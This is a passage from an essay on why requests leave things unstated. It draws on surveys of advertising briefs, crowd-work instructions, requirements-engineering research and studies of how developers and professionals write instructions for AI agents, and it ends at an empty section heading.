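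| Survey | Statement about clients' briefs | Marketers who agree | Agencies that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANA, 2015 | Clients provide clear assignment briefings | 58% | 27% |
| BetterBriefs, 2021 | Marketers write good briefs | 80% | 10% |
| BetterBriefs, 2021 | Briefs give clear strategic direction | 78% | 5% |
| BetterBriefs, 2021 | Briefs use clear and concise language | 83% | 7% |
| BetterBriefs, 2025 | Marketers are good at writing briefs | 79% | 6% |

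BetterBriefs has a commercial interest in finding that nearly everyone writes bad briefs because, as Creativepool notes, it sells training in writing briefs and judging creative ideas. BetterBriefs and the ANA both found that clients think better of their briefs than agencies do, but the ANA's gap was 31 percentage points, less than half the size of any of the others. The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on who asks and how.

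A larger problem is that the marketers and agency staff rated different briefs. Marketers judged their own, while agency staff judged briefs from their various clients and may have remembered a few dreadful ones most clearly. The two groups may also use different standards. A marketer might call a brief good because it contains all the facts, while an agency might call it bad because it gives no idea where to start. Agencies also have their own reasons to complain, since they can blame a bad brief when a client rejects a campaign.

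The surveys show that clients and agencies disagree about the quality of briefs, but they do not measure how often an agency misunderstood what a client wanted. The claim that poor briefs waste 33% of marketing budgets is even weaker, because it rests on respondents' estimates, which nobody checked against accounts or projects. British marketers estimated 26%.

Some of the complaints concern facts. Only 38% of British creative agencies said they were clear about the target group in the briefs they received, according to Creative Salon. This complaint is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, because the client presumably knows, or should know, whom it wants to sell to.

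Vafeas approached the question from the clients' side, in a peer-reviewed study based on interviews with 31 marketers at companies with revenue above $30 million. The interviews averaged 50 minutes. He put the agencies' usual complaints to the marketers and asked how they would respond. Their explanations match several of the reasons for leaving things out of a request:

- Writing the brief competes with a great many other tasks, and people leave it until the last minute. One client blamed the shortcuts on "a false impression that we're being efficient" and denied that marketers were lazy.
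- Some do not know exactly what they want when a project begins, and welcome the agency's help in working it out.
- Some leave information out on purpose, because a long brief can bury the main point.
- Senior marketers hand the work to junior colleagues, who have to learn by making mistakes.

The third explanation complicates the agencies' case, since leaving things out of a brief on purpose can make it better. The usual compromise was a template that client and agency designed together, which worked as a checklist without leading the client to include everything. Other clients wrote the whole brief with the agency. They said this took less time overall because the agency had fewer questions afterwards.

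Vafeas had only the clients' own accounts, with no agency ratings or finished campaigns to compare them with. Only 31 of the 200 managers he approached took part, and those who agreed to spend an hour discussing briefs may care more about them than most managers do. Still, the interviews help explain how 80% of marketers could be satisfied with briefs that disappoint their agencies. A marketer who has written a brief in a spare half hour may think it good for the time available, while the agency judges only the brief itself.

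### Crowd-work instructions

On a crowd-work platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a requester posts many small tasks, like labelling photographs, and strangers do them for a few cents each. The instructions have to contain almost everything the workers need to know, including what counts as a correct answer and how to handle unclear cases. Workers can write to the requester, but a reply may arrive after the tasks have gone to someone else, so a worker who is unsure usually has to guess or skip the task.

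Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argued in *Prototype Tasks* that requesters are partly to blame for poor results, because they leave out difficult cases and examples and so confuse even workers who are trying hard. Requesters have often blamed careless workers instead. In the study, requesters published a few sample tasks, read the workers' answers and comments, and revised the instructions before publishing the rest. In a field experiment, the revised tasks produced better work than the originals. This is more direct evidence of the writer's part than the advertising surveys offer, because the experiment tested the effect of changing the task.

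Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, surveyed 100 workers on the crowd-work platform CrowdFlower and collected workers' clarity ratings for about 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks. Workers attempted tasks they did not fully understand because they needed the income. They also tended to agree about which tasks were clear, which suggests that the instructions caused at least some of the confusion. There is plenty of advice on writing clear instructions, but Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, pointed out that there was little evidence of how specific features of a task affected the results. They systematically varied a model task to find out.

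A trial run finds common gaps much more reliably than rare ones. Imagine a requester who wants workers to mark photographs that show a dog, and who has not thought about drawings of dogs. If a share q of the pictures are such drawings, the chance that a random trial of n pictures includes at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A sample of 20 pictures has an 88% chance of including at least one drawing if one picture in ten is a drawing, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred is. The requester also has to notice the problem when it comes up. If every worker marks the drawings as dogs, there is no disagreement to reveal the gap in the instructions, and it stays hidden until someone looks at the answers.

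### Training, questions and who pays for a wrong guess

The less a writer and reader have in common, the more the writer has to spell out. Soldiers share years of training and a common vocabulary, and an agency may work with the same client for a long time, but a crowd worker and a requester usually share nothing beyond the task. Stewart quotes a general with experience of multinational command, who warned that giving this kind of freedom to people who don't really understand it is likely to cause chaos, and that coalitions therefore tend to fall back on detailed orders. An AI agent is an awkward case because it can know as much about programming as a trained colleague but as little about the company as a crowd worker.

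The three groups also differ in how easily they can ask questions. Agencies can stop work until they get the information they need, and many show the client rough ideas before developing one. Company commanders can ask while they are planning, but they had to respond to the surprises in Shattuck's study alone, as they might in battle. Crowd workers can hardly ask at all, so requesters run a trial and learn from the wrong answers what the instructions left out. A trial can also reveal misunderstandings that workers would not ask about because they have not noticed them. A developer could similarly have an agent change one file, then check the result before letting it change fifty.

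The three fields also differ in who suffers from a wrong guess. In war, it harms the soldiers and the wider operation, for which the commander has to answer. In advertising, both sides lose time and money when a client has to brief the agency again, and 69% of marketers and 73% of agencies told BetterBriefs that this happens too often. In crowd work, much of the harm can fall on the worker. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject work and refuse to pay for it, and rejections lower a worker's approval rating, which many requesters check before letting anyone take a task.

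This changes the earlier rule that a detail is worth writing when C < p × R, because the rule assumed that the writer bears all of R, the cost of repair. A requester who can reject a wrong answer without paying bears only part of R, so they have less reason to spend another minute on the instructions, even when that minute would save a hundred workers from the same mistake. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent can't pass on part of R in this way.

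## Requirements that software customers do not state

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a customer wants before building software for them. In the first step, called elicitation, a requirements analyst draws the requirements out of people who know the business but often not the software. The analyst can run workshops or show people an early version, but interviews are the most common method, as Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi note in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2016). The analyst then writes up the results for the developers.

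A software customer therefore has a trained listener whose job is to ask questions, which a person typing a request to an agent usually lacks. Requirements still go missing. Analysts have begun to hand some of the work to AI. *AI for Requirements Engineering* (2025) surveyed 55 software practitioners, and 58.2% said they already used AI for requirements. That figure measures adoption, not whether AI finds what customers leave out.

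### What the system does and how well it does it

A functional requirement specifies what the system does, such as "read the day's order file and return a list of parcels to ship". A non-functional requirement specifies how well the system does it, such as handling 50,000 orders in under a minute or letting a new developer change the shipping rules within a day. Non-functional requirements roughly match the quality standard in the earlier list of omitted content. The distinction is blurry. "Keep customer accounts secure" is non-functional, but it becomes functional once somebody decides that it means a login with a code sent by text message.

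Non-functional requirements tend to get lower priority than functional ones. *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (Robiolo, Scott and colleagues, 2019) cites interviews with 14 developers at two organisations, both of which put functional requirements first. It also cites a study in which software architects often did not document non-functional requirements at all, and what they did write was usually imprecise and rarely kept up to date.

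Customers probably leave out qualities such as speed partly because functions are easier to picture. A customer imagines pressing a button and getting a list, but rarely thinks about speed until a program is slow. Qualities are also harder to word, because "fast" needs a number the customer may not have. Robiolo and colleagues speculate that teams may not know how to document these requirements, or may trust standard practice to cover them. For example, a team might rely on good coding habits for maintainability, the ease of changing the program later.

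Their own data come from the 2018 round of NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), an international family of surveys of people who work on software projects. The round drew 488 responses from 42 countries, of which 398 were complete enough to use. Respondents said which qualities were particularly important in their project and which they covered in their requirements documents. In their conclusion, Robiolo and colleagues say that more than 22% of those who considered maintainability, reliability, usability or performance important did not document it. But their percentages are shares of all 398 respondents. Among only those who called a quality important, the gap is much larger:

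| Quality | Respondents who called it important | Share of these who did not document it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 107 | 64% |
| Portability | 77 | 60% |
| Maintainability | 228 | 54% |
| Reliability | 239 | 51% |
| Compatibility | 169 | 41% |
| Security | 205 | 39% |
| Performance | 233 | 39% |
| Usability | 255 | 38% |

So even people who know that a quality matters often leave it out of the document. Some of them may have done so because a company-wide standard already covered it. The analysis also has no comparable figures for functional requirements, so the evidence that people leave those out less often comes from the smaller interview studies.

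### How often requirements are incomplete or hidden

Researchers still rely on the previous NaPiRE round, from 2014 and 2015, for the ranking of problems. *Req-Space* (2026), a study of tools for reviewing requirements, cites it as evidence of what practitioners struggle with. Data collection for a newer round, redesigned around human factors and communication, had finished by October 2024, according to the ESEIW (2024) conference programme.

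*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2014/15 survey in which incomplete or hidden requirements ranked first among 21 problems. The researchers invited one representative per company, or one per business unit in some large companies, and 228 representatives in ten countries completed the questionnaire, 74 of them in Brazil. Each picked the five most critical problems from the list and said which of these had been a major cause of project failure.

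| Problem | Companies that named it | Of these, blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets (changing goals or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 (33%) |

Hidden requirements were thus the most common complaint, but companies that complained of moving targets were more likely to say that a project had failed because of them. Later accounts misreport these results. *Blurring Boundaries* (2020) reports that NaPiRE found incomplete requirements to be the most frequently stated reason for failure, but 43 companies gave that reason and 45 gave poor communication with the customer. A white paper from the German research institute fortiss cites the survey for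 the claim that 36% of errors in requirements work are known to lead to project failure, but the survey asked one person per company for an opinion and did not count errors or failed projects.

Respondents gave 91 causes for incomplete or hidden requirements. The two most common were that the people gathering the requirements were poorly qualified and that they lacked experience, at 9% each, followed by time pressure at 5%. These top two answers blame the people who should have asked, presumably the respondents' own colleagues, whereas agencies in the advertising surveys blamed the clients who wrote the briefs. But each was given only about eight times, which is a weak basis for assigning responsibility. Causes related to the incoming information, such as customers with no clear view of their own business, made up 34% in total, slightly more than the 29% related to people's skills and experience.

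### Four properties of a piece of knowledge

*Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) describes four reasons a customer may not share knowledge with an analyst. The customer may not realize its value, may try and fail to put it into words, may not know that they have it, or may withhold it on purpose for personal advantage. Advice on writing better requests does not help with the last of these. For instance, a clerk who alone understands a clumsy old procedure may see little reason to explain it to the people automating it.

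Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues developed the idea into a framework in *Unpacking Tacit Knowledge for Requirements Engineering* (2013). The framework describes each piece of knowledge by four properties, and a gap can occur in any of them. The accessibility example below comes from an interview by Ferrari and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
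| Expressible | Its holder could put it into words | A dispatcher spots fraudulent orders at a glance but cannot say how |
| Articulated | Its holder has put it into words | The dispatcher knows that an empty order file means a failed export, but never mentions it |
| Accessible | The other person can use it to reason, act or decide | An art historian explains that attributing paintings relies on "connoisseurship", a term the analyst does not know |
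| Relevant | It bears on the system | The dispatcher knows that the shop takes no orders on public holidays, but thinks this has nothing to do with the program |

Relevance differs from the other three because leaving out a fact that really is irrelevant does no harm. But customers can easily misjudge relevance, because it can depend on the program's design. Public holidays, for example, matter only if the program treats a day without orders as an error, and the dispatcher cannot know that it will.

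The framework helps separate the writer's part in a misunderstanding from the reader's. If the dispatcher never mentions the failed export, the analyst can learn about it only by asking or by finding it elsewhere. The art historian did speak, but the analyst lacked the background to understand. Asking a question would help in both cases. It would help less with the fraudulent orders, where the analyst might learn more from watching the dispatcher sort a hundred orders.

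Gervasi and colleagues, like Grice, regard leaving shared knowledge unsaid as a normal part of communication. Zappavigna (2007) argues in her doctoral dissertation that people do put their tacit knowledge into words, through grammatical patterns they are unaware of using, and she develops an interview method that looks for those patterns. If she is right, customers' sentences already contain some of the knowledge an analyst needs, in a form the customers would not recognize as an answer.

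### Ambiguity as a sign of something unsaid

Ferrari and colleagues expected ambiguity to be an obstacle in interviews but found that it often helped. They simulated 34 interviews in which 18 people described software they would like to have. Eleven were experts in fields such as health care or statistics, and seven were software engineers. The same analyst conducted every interview and marked 232 fragments that seemed ambiguous, about seven per interview.

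One customer wanted an app to show the waiting time for the next bus and the bus's location. The analyst could not see why the location mattered if the app already gave the waiting time, and asked. The customer wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, because in heavy traffic it might be better to travel another way. The customer had not stated this purpose, and it came up only because the location seemed unnecessary to the analyst.

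To explain such cases, Ferrari and colleagues divide accessibility into two steps. What the customer says is interpretable if the analyst can give it some meaning, and acceptable if that meaning fits what the analyst already believes about the system's goals, the requirements so far, the customer's field and how the program would work. Let k be what the customer means and k′ any other meaning. The customer's words are ambiguous when

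articulated(k) ∧ ¬articulated(k′) ∧ (¬accessible(k) ∨ interpretable(k′))

That is, the customer meant k and nothing else, but the analyst either could not grasp or accept k, or could read the words as k′. What happens next depends on which readings seem acceptable:

- No reading fits, as with the bus, so the analyst asks.
- Two readings fit. A customer wanted a display of what was going on in "specific areas", which could mean places or topics. The analyst asked, and the customer meant places.
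- Only a wrong reading fits, so the analyst carries on without asking.

The last case is the dangerous one. A customer who wanted an automatic baby swing said that its movement should change, because novelty soothed her daughter. The analyst took this to mean a change of speed. Later, while discussing the controls, the customer mentioned "three in this direction, two in this direction", which revealed that she had meant a change of direction. If they had stopped before reaching the controls, the wrong requirement could have gone into the document with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

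The count of 232 therefore leaves out any misreading that nobody noticed. The analyst was also the study's first author, whose earlier research was on detecting ambiguity, so an ordinary interviewer might have noticed fewer. Ferrari and colleagues say that the interviews were not a rigorous empirical study and that their counts are merely informative. The examples are still good evidence that asking about a puzzling phrase can reveal an unstated purpose. An AI agent that picks the most likely reading and starts work without asking misses the chance to learn of such a purpose, even when its reading is correct.

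### Requirements that appear only when the customer sees a result

Sometimes customers leave a requirement unstated because they have not thought of it yet, unlike in the earlier cases, where they knew it at least tacitly. One of Ferrari's customers wanted a device to monitor swimming training and said it would be nice to see the number of strokes per lap. The analyst, already imagining how the device would work, pointed out that laps vary in length. The customer came up with a new requirement only after understanding this problem: in a pool, the device should detect when the swimmer changes direction.

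A prototype, an early version made for people to try, raises many such questions at once. Suppose the dispatcher asks for a list of parcels and gets one sorted by order number. While walking back and forth across the warehouse with it, the dispatcher realizes that the list should follow the order of the shelves. The dispatcher had not mentioned this requirement earlier because they had never worked from a printed list and had no opinion about its order.

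The dispatcher could not have put this in the first request, however it was worded, because the preference came from trying one particular design. In Gervasi's framework, the dispatcher had no knowledge of it to articulate. Other designs would have raised other questions. In principle, a customer could consider every possible design beforehand and say what they would want from each, but ten yes-or-no design decisions already allow 1,024 different programs. The practical remedy is to show the customer something early, and a paper sketch of the list might have been enough here.

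In NaPiRE, 20 of the 228 companies gave "customer does not know what he wants" as a cause of their problems, including 8 of the 39 large companies that used agile methods. That phrase may cover both customers who had not decided and customers who could not explain what they wanted. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, since someone who says "I only knew when I saw it" may have known for years without being able to put it into words. A customer may also settle for whatever a prototype shows, just as a user may settle for an agent's polished result.

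*A Never-Ending Story* (2025) treats this kind of change as central to requirements engineering. It draws on the view in earlier work that requirements evolve throughout a project and cannot be fully separated from building the system.

### Whether complete specifications are worth writing

Agile development starts from the same observation. A team delivers working software in short cycles and adjusts it after each one. If requirements change and customers learn by seeing, a complete specification is impossible, and writing a long one partly wastes effort. *Blurring Boundaries* quotes the agile author Mike Cohn, who wrote in 2004 that "the idea of eliciting and capturing requirements is wrong."

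There is some evidence for the cost side of this argument. Wiesweg, Vogelsang and Mendez (2020), in *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering*, note that projects fail from too little requirements work and also from too much, which raises costs and frustrates developers. In the 2018 NaPiRE data, 59 of the 398 respondents documented security requirements without having named security as particularly important to their project. Some of that documentation may have been a sensible precaution, but some was probably unnecessary.

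The usual reply is that late repairs are expensive. The fortiss white paper reproduces figures from 1999, according to which an error that costs 1 unit to fix while gathering requirements costs 6.5 during implementation, 15 during testing and 80 after deployment. Under the earlier rule that a detail is worth writing when C < p × R, and taking C as 1 unit, these figures give the following thresholds:

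| When the wrong guess comes to light | Cost of repair (R) | Write the detail if the chance of a wrong guess exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 6.5 | 15% |
| Testing | 15 | 7% |
| After deployment | 80 | 1.25% |

The figures are old and should not be taken as exact. Agile teams can also use them to defend their approach, since a team that shows its work every two weeks finds many errors while they are still cheap to fix. But it finds only the errors that somebody can see in a demonstration. The dispatcher will notice a badly sorted list at once, while a program that becomes very slow in the Christmas rush, or that no other developer can understand, looks fine in a demonstration in June. The errors that demonstrations miss mostly involve non-functional requirements, which people already tend to leave out.

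Survey data give this reply modest support. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021) cites 17 interviews in which practitioners said that identifying quality requirements was one of the difficulties of agile work. In the 2018 NaPiRE data, an average of 27% of qualities were important but undocumented in fully agile teams, against 22% in fully plan-driven teams, which settle their requirements in advance. Those groups had only 63 and 37 respondents, so the difference may be due to chance. Plan-driven companies still had the problem in the 2014/15 round, when 51% of them and 48% of agile companies named incomplete or hidden requirements among their worst problems.

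A requester does not need to write a complete specification. They can leave visible details until the first version and write down the requirements whose absence would stay hidden until it did harm. A developer can see within a minute that the parcel list is in the wrong order, for example, but cannot tell from the list that the program also copies every customer's address into a log file. AI agents strengthen the case for this approach because they make a first version much less work to produce and replace.

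## How professionals write the same project for a colleague and for an AI

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 professionals describe one project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI, to see how the descriptions differed.

The researchers recruited participants from their own institution, Google DeepMind: seven software engineers, six researchers and three people who work on user interfaces. All the participants had long experience with AI tools that work on their own for a while, such as coding agents and "deep research" systems, which search the web and write a report.

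Participants imagined managing a team with a new member. They spent five minutes thinking of complex projects that would take a few months, chose one, and then had 20 minutes to write it up for a colleague and another 20 to write it up for an AI. Some wrote the colleague's version first and others the AI's, so that practice or tiredness would not favour either. The researchers gave no advice on how to write for either reader, and interviewed participants afterwards. They described the AI as "competent" and able to search the internet, run code and write documents. They named Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, as the latest models behind such a system.

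### Twice as many words for the AI

The AI versions averaged 346 words and the colleague versions 175. Lengths varied widely, with standard deviations of 220 and 132 words, which allow a rough check on whether chance could explain the gap. If the two lengths were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be

√((220² + 132²) / 16) ≈ 64 words

The actual difference of 171 words is about 2.7 times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

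Both kinds of text typically covered the reason for the project, its goals, milestones and open questions. For the AI, participants made three kinds of addition:

| Addition for the AI | Participants who made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed outputs | 16 of 16 | A score from 0 to 100 for how novel the user's research is, with reasons |
| Named sources | 8 of 16 | City departments to consult about building rules |
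| Check-in rules | 7 of 16 | A progress document that the AI must update every 24 hours |

Professionals included check-ins for colleagues too, but looser ones. A researcher planning a literature review on how technology can harm disabled people told the colleague to "feel free to set up regular 1:1s". For the AI, she wrote 15 steps that it "must follow strictly". It had to get her approval before starting the literature search and bring her doubtful cases regularly, for example every five to ten articles. Petridis et al. compare the colleague's version to a compass and the AI's to railway tracks.

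The AI version sometimes left out information that the colleague version included. One engineer, who wanted a tool to help people plan film scripts, removed the motivation from the AI version and kept only the task and the outputs. If one of those outputs had proved impractical, the AI would have had no stated purpose to help it choose a substitute, a problem that a commander's intent is meant to solve. Parts of his AI version, including an example conversation, were also still marked "to be filled in". Participants said that both their texts felt complete, but he at least would have added more to his AI version with more time.

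### One designer's home renovation

One designer wanted research for a major renovation of his house in San Francisco. In his text for the colleague, which is about 85 words long, he asks for a review of the city's building codes, rules and possible pitfalls for someone remodeling a single-family home. He explains that he has heard the planning process is incredibly difficult, and that he hopes to educate himself, gain confidence and avoid common mistakes.

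The AI version repeats all of this and adds about as many words again, telling the AI to go as broad as possible and review:

- the city's Building Department
- its Planning Department
- recent renovations of single-family homes in the Outer Richmond neighborhood
- the history of the building codes, and why they changed
- social media posts by people who recently went through the process
- anything else he would need for a full picture.

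He explained that he would hire a person because they knew where to look, and that if they didn't know to go to the planning department, "I shouldn't hire them in the first place". That is a good reason to leave out the first two items, but not the third. Outer Richmond is presumably where his house is, and even an expert colleague would have needed to be told that, as the AI was.

He doesn't say in either version what he wants to build, how much he can spend or how long the review should be. The rules for adding a storey probably differ from those for replacing a kitchen, so even the longer request is underspecified. He used the extra words to say where to look rather than to describe his own plans, which he knew best. The list also ends with an open invitation, so "railway tracks" describes the 15-step literature review much better than this request.

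### Four beliefs about the reader

Petridis and colleagues trace the difference between the versions to four beliefs, which concern the reader's judgment, drive, knowledge and capacity.

Participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose Postgres, a sophisticated system that he thought would be very hard to maintain on his project. He trusted a colleague to see that something simpler would do.

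They also expected the AI to keep going when it should stop, or "steamroll right ahead" as one participant put it, so they specified points where it had to pause. A colleague's drive seemed to depend on interest and a sense of ownership, and participants tried to win the colleague over with an inspiring goal or a phrase like "would you be interested in". One designer demanded a daily report from the AI and then had to add that it was otherwise free to explore. No participant told a colleague this, because they took a colleague's freedom to explore for granted.

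Participants thought the AI had read almost everything but might apply the wrong part of it. The researcher studying disability wanted to pick the background material herself because she didn't know where the AI's ideas about disability came from. Participants assumed that a colleague's expertise had already been tested during hiring.

Participants thought that an AI could read any amount at almost no cost, a belief about capacity that has nothing to do with distrust. One said she would never hand a human colleague 5,000 files at once. Another planned to have several pairs of agents compete because she assumed that agents and their time are free, which she called her "flying car assumption." Petridis and colleagues point out that employees of a large technology company rarely see the bill for computing.

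These beliefs fit the earlier rule that a detail is worth writing when C < p × R. Doubts about judgment and knowledge raise p, the chance of a wrong guess. An AI that does not stop raises R, because it builds more on the wrong guess before anyone notices. The belief about capacity brings in a cost that the rule left out, namely the reader's time and patience. If A stands for that cost, the detail is worth writing when

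C + A < p × R

Suppose that a list of sources takes one minute to write and has a 5% chance of saving 30 minutes of repair, an expected saving of 1.5 minutes. The list is worth writing for an AI if we count the AI's reading time as zero, but not for a colleague who needs a minute to read it, even before counting any offence at being told the obvious. People who trusted both readers equally would still write more for the AI, so we can't attribute all 171 extra words to distrust.

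### What participants left to the colleague

In the version for a colleague, participants mostly left out the sources, the exact form of the results, the working method and the tone, and they did so on purpose. Some said they would not tell a competent peer how to do their job or how to communicate. Others wanted the colleague to be able to change the project's direction. A colleague could also ask questions over the following months, so the text only had to start a conversation.

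The plan depends on the colleague knowing what the writer assumes they know. The imagined colleague was new to the team, so the writer could assume general expertise but not knowledge of the project. In the hospital handovers described earlier, even doctors with similar training often failed to convey their most important point. Petridis et al. did not have anyone read the versions written for a colleague, so 175 words may have been too few.

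### What participants wanted from an AI

Participants wanted an AI they could treat like a colleague, but also one that would question the request before starting work, partly because, as one said, people often don't have a clear picture of what they want. The engineer with the database example imagined an AI that would interrupt to ask "what is it you really want?" Participants also wanted the AI to remember the project as it developed and to exchange short messages with them often. One designer compared giving long instructions to commanding a Mars rover, where 18 minutes might pass before anyone could tell they had pushed the wrong button.

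At the same time, they wanted to stay blunt with the AI, without having to motivate or thank it. Frequent questions from the AI could bring back some of the effort they hoped to avoid. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that many people describe a compromise in which the AI does most of the work alone but the person keeps authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an AI to act "autonomously" but also wanted to approve major changes.

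Petridis and colleagues propose three features in response:

- The AI shows a rough draft, such as one finished paragraph of a literature review, so that the user can correct its depth and tone.
- It does a small test run of the whole job, for example with only a few papers.
- It agrees with the user beforehand on when to check in.

The first resembles a software prototype, and the second resembles the trial runs that some crowd-work requesters use. For example, the user can see if the test run skips a step. Petridis and colleagues have not built or tested any of the three.

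### Whether the extra detail helps

No agent carried out any of the projects, so the study is evidence of what people believe about AI, not of whether the longer version works better. To test that directly, researchers could give both versions to the same agent and have the writer judge the results. Also giving both to colleagues would show whether people trust colleagues too much. The writer should be the judge because, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes, an agent can pass a system's evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the task.

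The study's design may also exaggerate the difference. People who write two versions of a text within an hour, for two named readers, will probably feel that the versions should differ. Changing which version they write first does not remove that pressure. Having each person write only one version would avoid it, but the study would need many more people.

The participants were also unusual because they worked for a single AI company, used AI heavily and wrote specifications as part of their jobs. Petridis and colleagues suggest that people without technical training might have the same doubts about AI but respond by writing informal instructions or by not delegating at all.

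*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that in ordinary chats, by contrast, people write shorter, blunter and less formal messages to an AI assistant than to a human, with about the same amount of substantive detail. It suggests they may see the assistant as less socially sensitive or worse at nuance. People who doubt the reader's grasp of nuance can evidently write either a longer or a shorter message. Much of what people drop in a chat is politeness, and a wrong answer there does little harm, while a specification for months of work has to prevent serious mistakes.

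The participants' beliefs came from working with models from 2025 and earlier. Petridis and colleagues expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as AI gets better at inferring intent. They also suggest that users may give an agent more freedom as it builds a track record, much as managers do with new employees. Some of the extra detail would still be useful, because an agent with better judgment still wouldn't know where the designer's house is.

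### What experienced developers put in their prompts

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) studied how developers with at least three years of professional experience work with real AI agents. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a person trusts the AI and pays little attention to the code. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work on their own tasks for 45 minutes each, then interviewed each for 30 minutes. These developers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The researchers also sent a survey to 4,141 users of the code-sharing site GitHub who had been active on projects mostly related to AI. Of the 249 who replied (6%), 99 remained after the researchers removed unqualified respondents and answers that an AI seemed to have written.

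The survey asked respondents how they had prompted on their most recent task and whether they had included special information or used any tricks. Of the 99 respondents, 43 mentioned clear context and explicit instructions, as did 12 of the 13 observed developers. The question was open-ended, so the other 56 may do the same but not have thought to mention it. Eighteen respondents, possibly including some of the 43, used standing rules that apply to every request.

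Some respondents said they include file names, function names, variable names and error messages. One tries to cover every edge case, and another asks the agent to seek clarification if any detail is unclear. One respondent recommended treating the AI as "a smart kid that knows nothing about you and outside world". The Google DeepMind participants had a similar view of what the AI knows.

One developer wanted users of his program to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. In his prompt, he specified which keys they would press, where the score would appear on the screen and which part of the interface to leave alone for now. He set out three steps, named the functions to change and told the agent to do only the first step, but he did not say what the scores were for. Of the 13 developers, 12 used technical terms in their prompts, but only 7 ever gave the purpose of a feature.

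Developers may also leave quality standards unstated. In the survey, 67 respondents said they prioritized qualities such as correctness and readability when they used agents, but none of the ten most common kinds of context in the observed prompts was specifically about quality. Similarly, in the survey of software projects, many people called a quality important but did not document it. The comparison is loose, because some developers put such preferences in their standing rules, and the researchers may have counted other preferences as feature requirements.

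The largest prompt or plan that each observed developer used ranged from 43 to 917 words, with a median of 189, far below the average of 346 for the AI specifications. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary requests can be much less detailed. The observed developers relied on small steps as much as on detail. They typically gave an agent one or two steps per prompt, and nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change. Two had built plans of 70 or more steps with an agent's help, but neither let an agent carry out more than six steps at a time. Working this way makes an agent's wrong guesses easier to fix, so omissions from the prompt matter less.

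Twenty-eight respondents said agents were good at following well-defined plans, and two disagreed. All seven who mentioned vague or open-ended tasks said agents did them badly. But Huang and colleagues did not compare detailed and brief prompts for the same task. A developer who can write a precise plan may have an easier task or understand it better, and might have done well with a shorter prompt too.

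## What developers type to coding agents over a session

The 13 developers in Huang and colleagues' study knew that a researcher was watching. Logs of ordinary sessions avoid that problem and also show what developers write after the first request, once the agent has produced something to react to. Two research teams have collected such logs from public repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code and its history.

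### Messages in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 74,998 messages that 899 developers typed in 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot between September 2024 and March 2026. Both assistants work inside a code editor and can change the project's files. The developers used SpecStory, a tool that saves each chat as a text file in the project, and had published those files along with their code.

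Three researchers defined message categories by reading samples over four rounds, and a language model then used them to label every message. On 400 messages that two researchers labelled by hand, the model's average F1 score was 0.80. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds a wrong label or misses a right one.) About 30% of messages received more than one label, so the shares below total more than 100%.

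| What the developer does | Share of messages | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for new or changed code | 34.5% | "Can we convert back to cmdliner?" |
| Reports a failure | 24.0% | "table doesn't update until I refresh" |
| Asks a question | 19.2% | "what is calling combinedUrlActions?" |
| Has the assistant run tools or write documents | 16.5% | "Write down the changes in PROGRESS.md for me to track" |
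| Supplies facts or rules | 14.1% | "only analyze; do not modify the code" |
| Steers the session | 11.5% | "continue" |
| Asks for a check of code or results | 4.0% | "Is the current implementation correct in this form?" |

Tang and colleagues conclude that developers refine a program step by step and seldom describe the whole task at the start. They point out that only 5.9% of messages ask for something new, while 24.8% adjust something that already exists. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because opening messages make up just 15% of all messages. Requests for something new would therefore be fairly rare even if every developer began with a complete specification.

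A better sign of incomplete requests is the 7.2% of messages in which developers redirect the assistant because its code runs but doesn't do what they meant. That is about 5,400 messages, or roughly one for every two sessions. Some are as short as "Nope, still gray." Not all of these messages result from omissions. One developer had just added a field to the server side of a program and wanted the visible side to match, which they could hardly have asked for before adding the field.

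Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters, twice the length of later ones. They more often included facts (11.8% vs. 7.8%) and rules for how the assistant should behave (7.5% vs. 5.9%), such as "if you encounter an error, stop and ask me". By comparison, nearly half of the professionals at Google DeepMind wrote such rules for an AI, but they were planning months of work rather than starting an everyday session.

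A message's length is a poor guide to how much the developer has specified. A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer, and 9% had more than 1,000. Many of the long ones were mostly pasted error logs, which show what went wrong but not what fix the developer would accept.

More than half of the sessions ended within three messages. Tang and colleagues sorted the 4,864 longer ones into six types by the order of their labels. The largest group (24%) consisted mostly of successive adjustments, and another 20% were mainly debugging. In 9%, the developer gave a substantial instruction with constraints and then mostly typed "continue". This type comes closest to specifying a task up front. The types overlap heavily, so these shares are rough.

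### How often developers push back

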